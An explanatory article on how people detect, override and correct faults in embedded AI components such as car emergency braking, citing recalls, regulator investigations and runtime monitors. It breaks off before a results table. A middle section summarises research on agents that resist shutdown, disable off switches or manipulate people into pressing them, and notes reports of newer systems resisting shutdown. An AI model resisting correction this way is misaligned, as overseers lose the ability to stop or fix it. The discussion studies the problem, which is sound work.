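# Correcting and overriding AI components that have no conversational interface

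## What these components are and where people can reach them

An embedded component is a trained AI model that sits inside a device or control chain and passes its output to other parts, not to a person in words. Such models run in cars, cameras, pumps, hearing aids and mobile-phone masts, where they take in measurements and produce a number or a command. When one makes a mistake, nobody can ask it for a reason or tell it to stop. People have to use whatever its makers have provided, such as warning lights, stored records, pedals, switches and software updates. A component's corrigibility is how quickly, cheaply and surely people can find and correct its mistakes.

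An unverified complaint about a 2021 Honda Accord, reproduced in vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11721817* (2026), gives an idea of the driver's position. In March 2026 the owner told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, that the car suddenly brakes by itself at two bridges in town that cast a dark shadow across the road. The car behind once almost hit it. The owner said that Honda, when called, asked for hundreds of dollars for a dealer to diagnose the problem.

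The owner blames the shadow and may well be right. Honda's *CMBS™ Limitations*, a manual page on its collision-mitigation braking, lists the shadows of trees and buildings among the conditions that can mislead the radar or camera, and Kia's *Limitations of Forward Collision-Avoidance Assist* also lists shadow. But Honda separately warns that the brakes may come on when the car passes under a low structure at high speed. A shadow can affect only the camera, while a bridge deck can also return a radar echo, and the driver can't tell which one caused the braking. A dealer may not be able to help either. NHTSA had collected 1,294 complaints of unwanted braking in Honda CR-Vs and Accords when it widened its investigation, and many of those owners said that dealers could not reproduce the problem or called it normal.

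### The signal chain

A car's automatic braking system is a chain of parts. A sensor turns light, radio waves, sound or pressure into an electrical signal, which signal processing cleans up. A trained model interprets the signal and outputs a number, such as a distance or the probability that a pedestrian is ahead. A decision threshold turns that number into a yes or a no. A controller then calculates how strongly and for how long to act, and an actuator, here the brake, carries out the action. Models can be used at almost any of these stages, and one car may have several.

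Some components monitor the sensors. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Software to Enable B-Pillar Blindness Detection* describes a neural network that detects when a camera is blinded. On certain cars, the network did not check the camera in the pillar between the doors unless the driver had turned on the Full Self-Driving package, so the car could not warn that the camera was blinded. Other components use the sensor data to recognise objects, and can misidentify them. Mazda recalled 9,914 CX-90 SUVs because the braking system could mistake a vehicle's reflection for an approaching object, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Mazda Recalls CX-90 Over Sudden Automatic Braking*.

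The threshold can cause errors even when recognition works perfectly. If the software estimates the time to collision by dividing the gap to the vehicle ahead by the closing speed, a gap of 20 metres closing at 10 metres per second leaves 2 seconds. A car set to brake below 2.5 seconds would then brake, while one set to brake below 1.5 seconds would not. A more cautious setting catches more real collisions but also causes more false activations, which are interventions when none is needed. Engineers show this trade-off with a receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of real dangers caught against the share of harmless scenes that trigger a response. The regulator requested this curve from Honda, among other items.

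Hyundai recalled 421,078 Tucson and Santa Cruz vehicles in May 2026 over this kind of setting. The company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026), describes camera software "conservatively tuned" to detect an impending crash, which could brake earlier than the driver expected. Hyundai had received 376 reports, including four of crashes in which a following vehicle hit the car from behind. The new software changes when the brakes come on and at what distance from the vehicle ahead. The filing refers to "software logic" and does not mention a trained model, but OECD's *Hyundai Recalls 421,000 Vehicles Due to AI Braking System Malfunction* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, classifies the case as an AI incident. Outsiders often cannot tell which parts of a system were trained and which an engineer wrote by hand.

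Other devices have the same chain, but their models sit at different points in it. In a phone camera the models are mostly early in the chain, where they remove noise, balance colours and find faces to focus on, and the actuator is a small motor that moves the lens. In a radio network the sensor is an antenna. A model in the base station may estimate how buildings and movement have distorted a signal, or choose which beam to point at a phone, and the transmitter acts on the result. Factories put models close to the machinery. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in the US and six other countries, notes that some programmable logic controllers (the small industrial computers that run a pump or a production line) now run lightweight pre-trained models. The models spot anomalies,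 balance loads or keep the process in a known safe state.

### Frozen and adaptive components

Most embedded models stop learning before the device reaches its user. The chip that runs a model is often too small to train it. Nobody in the field supplies the right answers either, so the Accord cannot learn that the road under the bridge was empty. And a manufacturer that has tested a model for safety wants only that model on the road.

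A frozen model changes only with its firmware, the stored software that runs the device's hardware. Hyundai's *Front View Camera Forward Collision Avoidance (FCA) Logic Improvement (Recall 302)* (2026) instructs the technician to connect a diagnostic tool, compare the camera's software version with a list, load the new version and check for fault codes. The job takes 0.3 hours of labour. If a particular code appears, the technician also recalibrates the camera, which adjusts it to the position of its lens but does not train the model. Freezing lets the technician identify a car's software from its version number, but it also means that a fault in one car is present in every car with that version.

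A frozen model can still perform worse over time. CISA warns of drift, in which a change in the production process gives the model data unlike anything in its training set.

Adaptive components are rarer. Some learn locally from their own measurements. Others take part in federated learning, in which each device computes a small change to the model from its own data and sends only that change to a server, which combines the contributions into a new model for all the devices. In both cases, the firmware version alone no longer determines how a unit behaves. Two controllers that left the factory identical may differ a year later, and an engineer who restores an old copy may see the fault return as the component learns from the same conditions again. Where AI updates control logic during operation, CISA recommends safety limits, independent sensors and points at which a person must step in,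 because problems can escalate before staff notice. It also tells plants to keep a record of a known good state so they can judge when to restore from a backup.

### Risks that begin in the sensor

In *Materiality and Risk in the Age of Pervasive AI Sensors*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2024) argue that sensors are not neutral and that faults can lie in them as well as in the model. They sort sensors by where the computing takes place. A traditional sensor only measures. An internet-connected sensor sends its measurements elsewhere for storage, and a later type sends them to a model in the cloud. An "Edge AI" sensor runs the model on the device or on something nearby, such as the user's phone. A "TinyML" sensor runs it on the sensor's own microcontroller and may pass on only the answer, such as whether a person is standing in front of it. Embedded components belong mainly to these last two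 types.

The paper then grades the types on seven qualities that the US standards institute NIST expects of trustworthy AI, among them validity, safety, explainability and fairness. The grades are the researchers' judgement rather than measurements, but they give specific reasons. Anyone can check a digital thermometer in boiling water, but the maker of an Edge AI or TinyML sensor often cannot maintain its calibration remotely once it is in use, and a sensor without a stable connection cannot report that it is failing. Engineers also have to compress a model to fit it onto a small chip, which tends to worsen existing biases. Makers of TinyML devices often develop the sensor and the model together and leave neither open to change.

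Errors involving skin tone can start in the hardware. Sloane and colleagues point out that a digital camera's light-sensitive chip and the software behind it both affect how skin tones appear in the image that face detection then uses. Oxygen-saturation sensors need calibration to the patient's skin tone to work properly. Better training of a model that uses the sensor's output cannot recover detail the sensor never recorded.

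They favour sensors that process everything internally and release only a high-level result. This protects privacy, but it keeps the raw signal out of reach of an investigator who needs it to find out why the device went wrong. Their claim that the design also makes the device easier to audit is therefore open to doubt, though it may hold for an auditor who wants to know what data leaves the device.

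### What stands in for a conversation

A person who disagrees with a chatbot can ask why it gave an answer, object, and tell it to stop. Embedded components have substitutes for all of these, but the substitutes vary widely in quality.

People can't ask these components why they acted, so they have to rely on telltales and logs. A telltale is a warning light or symbol that shows a system's state, such as a blocked camera. It can show only conditions that the designers foresaw, and Hyundai listed the available warning for the early braking in its recalled cars as "None". Logs hold more detail. The regulator asked Honda about stored braking events, including the speed at the start and end, the duration, the hardest braking commanded and the system that commanded it. Such a record can establish that the car braked by itself, but none of those entries shows how the camera interpreted the road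 ahead. Honda supplied its answers in files marked as confidential. Plant engineers are better off if they follow CISA's recommendation to log the inputs and outputs of every AI component.

A driver who objects to how the system behaves can change a setting where one exists, such as how early a warning sounds. The driver can also complain to the manufacturer or regulator, but this is slow because it means waiting for an update.

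Drivers, however, have a good substitute for telling automatic braking to stop, and at speed it is quicker than speaking. According to Toyota's RAV4 manual, pressing the accelerator strongly or turning the steering wheel sharply cancels automatic braking while it is under way.

A manufacturer might be able to add a language model that answers questions after an event. For industrial control, CISA places language models in the business network, away from the machinery, and advises that they "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions because they can fabricate plausible falsehoods. CISA also considers it an open question whether today's explanation tools are good enough for industrial plants.

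### Overriding, switching off and correcting

An override replaces the component's output once and leaves the component unchanged. The Toyota driver overrides the component by pressing the accelerator, and Tesla drivers' usual response to unexpected cruise-control braking was also an override (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2026). The same braking can happen again the next time the same conditions arise.

Switching a component off removes all its decisions, good and bad, and leaves the work to a fallback, which in a car is usually the driver. In a complaint on vindecoder.site, *NHTSA ODI #11578837* (2024), the owner of another 2021 Accord reports turning the braking function off at every start because Honda's service staff said it could not be disabled permanently. One reason to make this inconvenient is that automatic emergency braking (AEB) cuts rear-end and similar crashes by about 60 percent, according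 to data cited in a Japanese transport ministry notice about unneeded braking (MLIT's *運転支援システムの特性や限界を知ってみよう！* (2025), roughly "Get to know the features and limits of driver-assistance systems"). An owner who switches it off to avoid a rare false activation loses that protection on every trip.

A correction is a lasting change to the component or its settings that alters its future decisions, such as Hyundai's new camera software. Manufacturers sometimes switch a function off while they prepare a correction. For example, Claims Journal (2021) reports that Tesla found in October 2021 that a software update could trigger false emergency braking, so it cancelled the update for cars that had not yet installed it and disabled automatic emergency braking (AEB) on the affected cars.

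### Who can reach which control

Four parties have a stake in these decisions. The operator, such as a driver or plant engineer, uses or supervises the device. The affected person bears the consequences without controlling the device. The manufacturer and its suppliers build and update the component. Hyundai's camera, for example, came from the parts maker Mobis, which helped investigate the fault. The regulator sets rules and can demand information.

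| Control | Operator | Affected person | Manufacturer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telltales | Sees them | No access | Designs them | Can require them |
| Logs | Seldom in a car, often in a plant | No access | Reads them | Can demand them |
| Pedals and manual controls | Uses them | No access | Decides what they override | Can set rules |
| Off switch | Sometimes, often until the next start | No access | Can disable connected devices remotely | Can press for it |
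| Settings and thresholds | A few | No access | All | Can ask to see them |
| Firmware | Accepts or fetches an update | No access | Writes and issues it | Can press for a recall |
| Complaint | Can file one | Can file one | Receives it | Receives it |

The affected person's column is nearly empty, even though this person may be the one who gets hurt. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which covers an estimated 250,000 Daimler trucks, describes false emergency braking as "a hazard to other motorists" and lists 24 reports of crashes, 13 of injury and one of a death. A motorist behind such a truck has no control over its brakes and can only keep a longer distance.

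The regulator, NHTSA, cannot adjust the brakes either, but it has considerable influence over the manufacturer. Hyundai first proposed a service campaign for its early-braking cars, then decided on a formal safety recall after feedback from NHTSA. InsideEVs quotes the agency's position that a manufacturer that mitigates an unreasonable safety risk through an over-the-air update must also file a recall notice.

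Unlike car buyers, operators of industrial plants can negotiate terms with the vendor before they buy. CISA advises them to have the vendor specify the conditions under which AI features can be turned off, give the operator control over turning them off, and disclose any signs it finds that the AI can take inappropriate action.

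## What makes a component without goals correctable

David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology policy, wrote about corrigibility in 1980 as a property of decisions about technology. AI researchers later gave the word a different meaning for agents, systems that choose actions to reach a goal. The braking model in a car has no goal in that sense, so the work on agents only partly applies to it, though it makes a good checklist for engineers. Collingridge's older account fits embedded components better, and engineers can use it to estimate roughly how much harm a fault will do before someone removes it.

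### Why an agent might resist correction

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues asked in *Corrigibility* (2015) how to build a capable AI system that has no reason to resist correction. An agent that always picks the action it expects to score highest on its goal has a reason to keep its off switch from working, because shutdown usually means a lower score. This is true even though its programmers never intended it.

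One obvious fix is to award the agent points for shutting down when someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that this can give the agent a reason either to prevent the button press or to cause it. For example, an agent that expects 10 points from carrying on and 4 from shutting down will accept a small loss to stop people pressing the button. If shutting down earns 15 points, it will accept a small loss to get the button pressed, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. Making the two outcomes equally valuable, a technique known as utility indifference, creates a new problem. If such an agent writes the control software for construction machines, it will not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make them obey the stop button.

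Researchers have made progress since then. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, rewrites an agent's goal so that the agent pursues the reward it predicts it would get if it could refuse updates without penalty. The agent then has nothing to gain by actually refusing. But *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a survey from September 2026, still lists how to design agents that defer to legitimate authority while refusing misuse as an unsolved problem.

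Embedded components mostly escape this problem. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) offers a test: a predictor is not an agent if its training never selected its outputs for their consequences. The test was written for a far more capable system that assigns probabilities to statements in ordinary language, but it also applies to a camera's pedestrian classifier, which was trained to match labels on images, regardless of what happened on a road afterwards. Controllers that learn from the results of their actions may fail the test, and even simple controllers can counteract a person's override.

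A component can pass this test and still be badly wrong. Bengio and colleagues leave harm from honest mistakes out of their safety argument, but these mistakes are the main problem with embedded components. They also point out that a predictor without goals can still be part of an agentic system.

### The four conditions applied to a frozen classifier

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it meets at least these four conditions. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report them. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it builds new subsystems or modifies itself.

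A frozen classifier trivially meets the requirement that a system tolerate correction. Its calculation doesn't represent technicians or off switches, so it can't work against them. Soares and colleagues wrote in 2015 that people could simply stop and modify the AI systems of the day. This is still true of a camera classifier, although Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that some newer systems resist shutdown.

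A model on a chip with no update port does not resist correction, but nobody can correct it. Designers have to provide a way to make corrections, and European law requires this for machinery. The Council of the EU's text of the Machinery Regulation (2023) requires that machinery whose behaviour evolves by itself can be corrected "at all times". Where a machine needs an emergency stop, the stop must work in every operating mode. The European Parliament's *Revision of the Machinery Directive (REFIT)* records that the Council adopted this text without amendments. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since amended the law as part of an effort to simplify AI rules.

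The condition about manipulation and deceit loses its meaning for a classifier, which has no beliefs about its engineers and gains nothing by fooling them. It can still mislead people, for instance by giving a 97 percent probability to an object that isn't there, but engineers treat that as an error to measure and reduce. Only the designers' duty to keep people informed still applies. The Machinery Regulation requires makers of self-evolving control systems to enable the recording of data on the software's safety-related decisions, and sets a retention period of one year. The data serves only to show a national authority that the machine conforms, so this rule gives an injured worker no access to it.

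A classifier also won't repair or report a broken safety measure unless someone builds a function for that, such as Tesla's network for detecting a blinded camera. Machine builders have an older solution, which is to design the machine so that a failure stops it. Under the regulation, if part of an interlocked guard fails, the machine must stop or must not start. Stopping works well for a metal press but is a poor default for a ventilator or a car on a motorway, which need a fallback instead.

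The last condition, preserving correctability in new subsystems, does not apply to a frozen model, which builds no subsystems and never rewrites itself. However, its makers do similar things when they issue a new version or connect the device to others. An update that broke the update mechanism would make the device impossible to correct. The regulation also addresses a problem much like the building-machine problem by requiring that, where machines work together, the stop controls can stop all related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. The condition partly applies in its original sense to adaptive components, and the regulation requires makers to prevent any change of settings or rules, including during learning, that could lead to a hazardous situation.

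Having no goals also makes external safeguards more useful. Soares and colleagues warn against putting safeguards around an agent that already has an incentive to misbehave, because it may search for gaps in them. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. A braking classifier doesn't search for gaps, so a cap on how hard it can brake, or a runtime monitor (a separate check that flags or blocks suspect inputs or outputs), can be a good remedy. Such a check may still fail by accident, such as when it relies on the same blinded camera as the classifier. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests moving more capable systems in the same direction by making them more like tools or services and less like broadly autonomous agents.

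### The person's share of the work

A device with a working off switch can still be out of control if nobody knows when to use it. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a version of corrigibility by behaviour, without reference to intentions, which makes it easier to apply to a component that has none. It has three parts:

- **Obedience:** if the person requests shutdown, the system shuts down with probability 1.
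- **Vigilance:** the person requests shutdown whenever letting the system continue has a lower expected value than stopping it.
- **Caution:** on average, shutting the system down leaves the person no worse off than a chosen neutral level.

Carey and Everitt prove that if a system is obedient and cautious, and ensures that the person is vigilant, its expected value for that person is at least zero. They stress that this is a joint property of the system and a particular human.

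When the owner of the 2021 Accord turns automatic braking off at every start, the function obeys, and the owner counts as vigilant because the definition allows a person to request shutdown more often than necessary. Caution is the weak point, because the owner gives up protection against real collisions. In a plant, caution usually depends on a fallback that can take over the pump or the line. Vigilance is hardest to achieve when a false activation comes without warning and lasts a second.

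Being correctable doesn't make a component beneficial. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that the two properties are logically independent, so a system can accept correction and do harm on average, or do good on average and not accept correction. For example, automatic braking can prevent many crashes even if the car's owner cannot get a fault in it fixed, while a harmful component that is easy to update keeps doing harm until someone updates it.

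### Corrigible decisions about technology

Collingridge was concerned with decisions about technology. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes his definition, under which a decision is highly corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake imposes only small costs that they can eliminate quickly and at little expense. For an embedded component, the decision is the manufacturer's choice to install a certain model with a certain setting. Hyundai's decision to ship its cautious camera software is an example, and each unwanted braking is one of its consequences.

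Four quantities determine how corrigible such a decision is. Monitoring cost is the expense of looking for mistakes, such as storing braking records and paying people to read complaints. Error cost is the damage a mistake does while it lasts. Response time runs until the remedy takes effect. Control cost, as Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, explain it, is the cost of applying the remedy. If every car in Hyundai's recall needed the workshop job, dealers would spend about 126,000 hours on it. An over-the-air update would avoid most of that labour. (Collingridge also wrote that people usually pay for corrigibility with high control costs. There the phrase covers the price of building controllability in, which is a different expense.)

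Collingridge's best-known argument, the dilemma of control, explains why corrigibility is hard to achieve. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. The standard example was the car, whose makers could have altered the design in 1908, when nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that change also becomes politically harder, because groups with an interest in keeping the technology as it is grow up around it.

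The same dilemma exists on a smaller scale for each embedded model. Before the cars are sold, engineers can easily retrain the model, but they haven't seen every bridge whose dark shadow might cause an error. Drivers report these bridges after the sale, when the model is already in hundreds of thousands of cars. Software updates ease the problem because they let engineers keep changing the model, although they help much less with the sensor and the chip, which stay as they were manufactured.

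Besides correction, Collingridge recommended measures such as keeping alternatives available, preferring options with low fixed costs when the cost of a remedy is unknown, and choosing technology whose performance suffers little from a mistake. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers often overlook this advice. A plant that keeps its manual valves follows it, as does a carmaker that can fall back on an earlier software version.

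Collingridge also distrusted large, inflexible installations with long lead times, such as nuclear power stations. A fleet running the same embedded model resembles one large installation in one respect: a single decision puts the model into every unit, even though the model itself is small and easy to copy.

Genus and Stirling also point out that Collingridge wanted the people a technology affects to take part in decisions, but didn't say how to identify them or give them influence. These questions are still mostly unanswered for embedded components, as the few controls available to affected people show.

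### Croy's objection

The philosopher Croy accepted that corrigibility matters but objected to the way Collingridge recommended it. If nobody in 1908 could predict air pollution, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either. Advice to take the most corrigible path is then useless, because the developer cannot tell which path that is or how much to spend on it. No developer can put every resource into detecting and correcting errors. Mistakes are certain, but they may be trivial or rare, so Croy concluded that people should build in only as much controllability as they need.

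Collingridge argued that people can judge a system's flexibility without knowing how its surroundings will affect it. Croy replied that whether the benefits of flexibility outweigh its drawbacks depends on those surroundings. A braking model that misreads reflections, for example, does little harm on a country lane but a great deal in dense traffic.

Croy held that prediction comes in degrees. The consequences of an electric car in 1990 were much easier to foresee than those of a car in 1908. The consequences of embedded AI are easier still to foresee, because a manufacturer can measure much of what Collingridge thought unknowable. Engineers can play recorded drives through a braking model and count how often it brakes unnecessarily at each threshold setting. They know before the sale whether the car can receive updates wirelessly and roughly how long a workshop visit takes. The Machinery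 Regulation requires some of this work, since the manufacturer must set the limits of safety functions in its risk assessment. According to the European Parliament, a third party must also assess certain safety components that use machine learning and evolve by themselves, though that description poorly fits a model that stopped learning at the factory.

Rare errors are much harder to measure. If a fault occurs at random an average of λ times per hour, the chance of seeing none in N hours of testing is e^(−λN), which drops to 5 percent when λN is about 3. So 100,000 hours of testing without a fault shows only that the rate is probably below 3 per 100,000 hours. In 400,000 cars that each drive an hour a day, a rate just under that limit would mean nearly 12 wrong interventions daily. The calculation also assumes that the test roads resemble the roads where people will drive.

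So Croy's first point, that nobody can estimate the costs early, is too strong for embedded components, although it still holds for rare events and unfamiliar conditions. The second point, that controllability is worth increasing only up to some limit, is right, but applying it requires a way to work out the limit.

### A working measure

The following formula is a synthesis. Neither Collingridge nor Croy proposed it, but it combines the quantities they discussed with the possibility of an override:

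**Expected harm = devices × wrong decisions per device per day × harm per wrong decision × share not overridden in time × correction time in days**

Correction time runs from when the faulty version enters use until the remedy reaches the devices. It includes the time to notice the fault, decide on a remedy and get it onto the devices. If devices receive the remedy on different days, correction time is the average across them. "Harm per wrong decision" means the average harm from a wrong decision that nobody overrides. It should include harm to people who have no control over the device, such as the driver of the car behind.

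Two hypothetical braking components are each installed in 100,000 cars. Component A's maker can update it over the air. Component B is four times as accurate, but correcting it requires waiting for a supplier and a workshop visit.

| | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions per car per day | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
| Harm per wrong decision | €200 | €200 |
| Share not overridden in time | 0.5 | 0.5 |
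| Correction time | 30 days | 180 days |
| Wrong decisions before correction | 6,000 | 9,000 |
| Expected harm | €600,000 | €900,000 |

Component A does less harm than B because it makes errors four times as often but for only a sixth of the time. With everything else equal, the component with the lower error rate multiplied by correction time does less harm. B would do no more harm than A if its maker could correct it within 120 days, or if drivers could cancel more of the unwanted braking, so that the share not overridden fell from a half to a third.

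The maker can also use the formula to partly answer Croy's question of how much controllability to buy. Each day of delay in correcting component B leads to 50 wrong decisions. The driver fails to correct 25 of them, which cause €5,000 of harm. Cutting the correction time by 60 days is therefore worth €300,000 for this fault. If a wireless update system costs more than that, one such fault doesn't justify it. Several might, but the maker has to guess how many will occur.

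But the comparison favors component A because it stops on the day of the correction. Suppose the cars stay in use for ten years and B's correction removes all its errors. Before correction, A made 3,000 fewer wrong decisions than B, but it runs for another 3,620 days after its own update. If that update leaves 0.83 errors a day across the fleet, about 0.4 percent of the original 200, A loses its entire advantage. Correction time therefore matters most for faults that an update can remove, while accuracy matters more for errors that will persist in every version.

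### Where the measure breaks down

A component can be wrong by acting or by failing to act, and the two kinds of error need separate counts. A manufacturer that responds to false braking by switching off automatic braking eliminates the first kind in a day, but it then has to count the collisions that the brakes would have prevented.

An average harm per error can conceal a small chance of catastrophe. An average of €200 could mean that every error costs €200, or that one in 50,000 costs €10 million and the rest cost nothing. For the 3,000 errors that component A's drivers fail to override, the formula gives €600,000 in both cases. But in the second case, those errors most likely do no harm, and there is about a 6 percent chance of a disaster. Where a single error could kill many people, a regulator may reasonably refuse to accept even a low average and set a limit on the worst case.

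Multiplying by the number of devices also assumes that an error does no more harm when others happen at the same time. If one mobile-phone mast fails, phones can often connect to a neighbouring mast, but if the same model fails in every mast at once, there may be no working mast nearby, and each error does more harm. Identical frozen models make such joint failures more likely because they share weaknesses and may be exposed to the same weather or receive the same bad update.

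The most serious gap is a fault that nobody notices, because its correction time is the rest of the device's life. For component B, that is ten years instead of 180 days, which raises the expected harm from €900,000 to about €18 million. Some faults are much more likely than others to stay hidden. Drivers know that something went wrong when their car brakes for a shadow, but they may mistake a crash caused by a failure to brake for an ordinary accident.

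## Noticing a wrong decision

A driver who feels the car brake on an empty road can notice the fault in about a second, while other faults can take years to emerge as complaints build up in a regulator's files. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide human oversight along similar lines, into people who watch single outputs in real time, developers who study aggregate results, and compliance staff who enforce rules. They also point out that people can only catch errors that are detectable. Many errors in embedded components are undetectable, at least to the person using the device.

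### What the operator feels

The owner of the 2021 Accord felt the car brake, saw nothing in the way and knew at once that something was wrong. This check needs no equipment and works because the driver has an independent view of the road. The same kind of check works for any component whose output visibly moves something, such as a steering wheel or a crane.

People are much less likely to notice a wrong decision when the model sits early in the signal chain. If a base station chooses a poor beam, the phone's owner gets a slow connection and probably blames the coverage. If a camera's noise reduction smooths away a distant face, the photographer sees a clean picture. Neither person has the correct output to compare with the one they got.

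A missed detection usually gives the operator no signal that anything went wrong. If a braking model overlooks a cyclist but the driver sees the cyclist and brakes in time, the driver never learns that the car would have carried on. Most misses go unnoticed and cause no harm in this way, until one happens while the driver isn't paying attention. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a publication of the EU's data protection supervisor, warns against assuming that operators will inevitably detect anomalies. People who believe this rely on the system too much, which makes them worse at catching its mistakes.

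### Warning lights and silent failures

A telltale comes on when an electronic test fails, for example because a sensor doesn't respond, its voltage is out of range, its messages arrive late or something covers the lens. Telltales are therefore good at detecting broken wires, dead sensors and mud on the lens. The US rule that will make automatic emergency braking compulsory also requires a malfunction warning. NHTSA relaxed the rule's timetable in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*.

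None of these tests compares the model's answer with what is on the road. When a clean, working camera delivers a sharp picture and the classifier gives a 2 percent probability to a pedestrian who is there, every voltage is normal, every message is on time, and no warning light comes on. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) call such a miss silent because the software that plans the car's path gets no indication that an object is missing. A confident false detection sets off no warning light either.

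A manufacturer can train another model to recognise poor visibility and switch on a warning, but that model can fail silently too. Tesla introduced one when it began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. It is meant to alert drivers using the Full Self-Driving package when glare, fog or dust degrades the cameras' view. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the regulator found that the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in which the software had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The warning and the driving software depended on the same cameras, so glare could make both fail at once. Tesla estimated that an improved version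 of the warning system might have affected three of the nine crashes.

NHTSA has since upgraded the investigation. Its July 2026 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), said that the drivers may not have known that conditions had exceeded the system's abilities, or that they had to act. NHTSA asked for the warning system's thresholds, its counts of true and false alarms, and a description of any conditions it cannot recognise. It also asked why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying, but a driver watching the road is also more likely to miss a real one. The answers were due on 12 August, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for some of them.

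### Checking one part against another

A disagreement check compares a component's estimate with a second estimate of the same quantity, which may come from another sensor (such as a radar beside a camera), a different model, or a simple formula. For example, the level in a tank can rise only as fast as inflow minus outflow allows, so a controller can reject a model's estimate that the tank filled in a second. Engineers set a tolerance, such as two metres for a distance estimate, and a minimum duration so that small or brief differences don't trigger the alarm.

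Comparing the outputs of different kinds of perception model is one of the few checks that can reveal when a model has confidently missed an object, because a radar may detect a car that the camera missed. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes such a check for automated vehicles, which detected inconsistencies between the models. The test was qualitative, gave no error rates, and did not cover the planned switch to a simpler driving mode after an alarm.

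The check fails when both estimates are wrong in the same way. If two detectors each miss 1 percent of pedestrians and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only 0.01 percent of the time. But if half of each detector's misses happen in fog that blinds both, both miss the same pedestrian at least 0.5 percent of the time, fifty times as often. Two different models that use the same camera are more likely to share blind spots than one that uses a camera and one that uses radar.

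A disagreement also doesn't show which side is wrong. A car that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle will brake needlessly more often, while one that waits for both will miss more obstacles. And many vision tasks have no simpler second method to compare against, since there is no straightforward alternative to neural networks for complex computer vision (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*).

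Drivers' reactions can help reveal objects that a car's detection model missed. If a driver brakes hard while the model reports a clear road, the car can save a recording for engineers to examine. Many of these recordings will show no missed detection, since people also brake for potholes and wrong turns. The recordings will also leave out objects that both the model and the driver missed.

### How a runtime monitor works

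A runtime monitor checks for signs that a component's answer is unreliable, so it doesn't need a second answer to compare against. These signs can appear in several places.

A monitor can measure how far an input lies from the training data. In the simplest version, engineers calculate the average and standard deviation of some property, such as brightness, across the training images. If the average is 120 and the standard deviation is 20, an image with a brightness of 190 lies 3.5 standard deviations away, and a monitor with a limit of 3 flags it. This catches conditions that nobody trained the model for. But Dario and colleagues stress that an unfamiliar input is not the same as a wrong decision. Models often handle unfamiliar images correctly, and this kind of monitor cannot detect their occasional failures on ordinary ones.

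A system can also flag any output whose confidence score falls below a threshold. This catches uncertain outputs but misses confident errors. It works especially badly for missed objects, because an object the detector never proposed has no score.

More elaborate monitors read the network's internal values. Engineers record the range of these values when the model is right, and the monitor flags any case that falls outside that range. This requires access to the model's internals, which a carmaker may not have if it buys a sealed camera from a supplier.

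Finally, a monitor can test whether the outputs are physically plausible. A pedestrian who is 20 metres away in one frame and 45 metres away a tenth of a second later would be moving at 250 metres per second, so at least one of the two positions is wrong. Objects that flicker in and out of existence or have impossible sizes are also suspect. These rules are easy to understand and take little compute, but they don't catch mistakes that stay consistent, such as a shadow that the model steadily takes for a stationary obstacle.

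These checks each cover a single moment. Detecting drift requires statistics collected over days or weeks, because each input may look normal on its own. A monitor might track the average brightness of a factory camera's images, or how often the model reports a defect. If the defect rate creeps from 1 percent to 3 percent, either the products or the model has become worse, and somebody has to inspect a sample to find out which. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends checking both single inputs and shifts in the data as a whole, and suggests that an alarm can prompt retraining.

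### Two tests on perception systems

Yatbaz and colleagues built a monitor for a detector that finds road users in lidar (laser scanner) data. They counted a frame as an error if the detector missed at least one road user in a strip 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side, or misplaced one by more than 3 metres. The monitor summarised the detector's internal values over four successive frames and estimated the chance of a miss. The test data had 6,019 frames from 150 recorded drives, and 918 of the frames contained an error.

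The monitor did only slightly better than guessing. Given one frame with an error and one without, it picked out the one with the error about 70 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for a version that looked at one frame at a time. The detector's own confidence did worse than chance, at 44 percent, probably because crowded scenes produce more misses and also more high scores for the objects the detector does find. The monitor's final stage takes less than a fifth of a millisecond on an ordinary processor, so computing time is hardly an obstacle.

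Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on a model that finds the runway in images taken during landing. One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the intended approach. Another compared four properties of the image, including brightness and the amount of edges, with the training data. The third examined the model's internal values. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the model had not trained on. The model made an error on about 20 percent of the images, under a strict standard for how closely its outline had to match the runway.

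The table gives the results, some of them calculated from the published figures.

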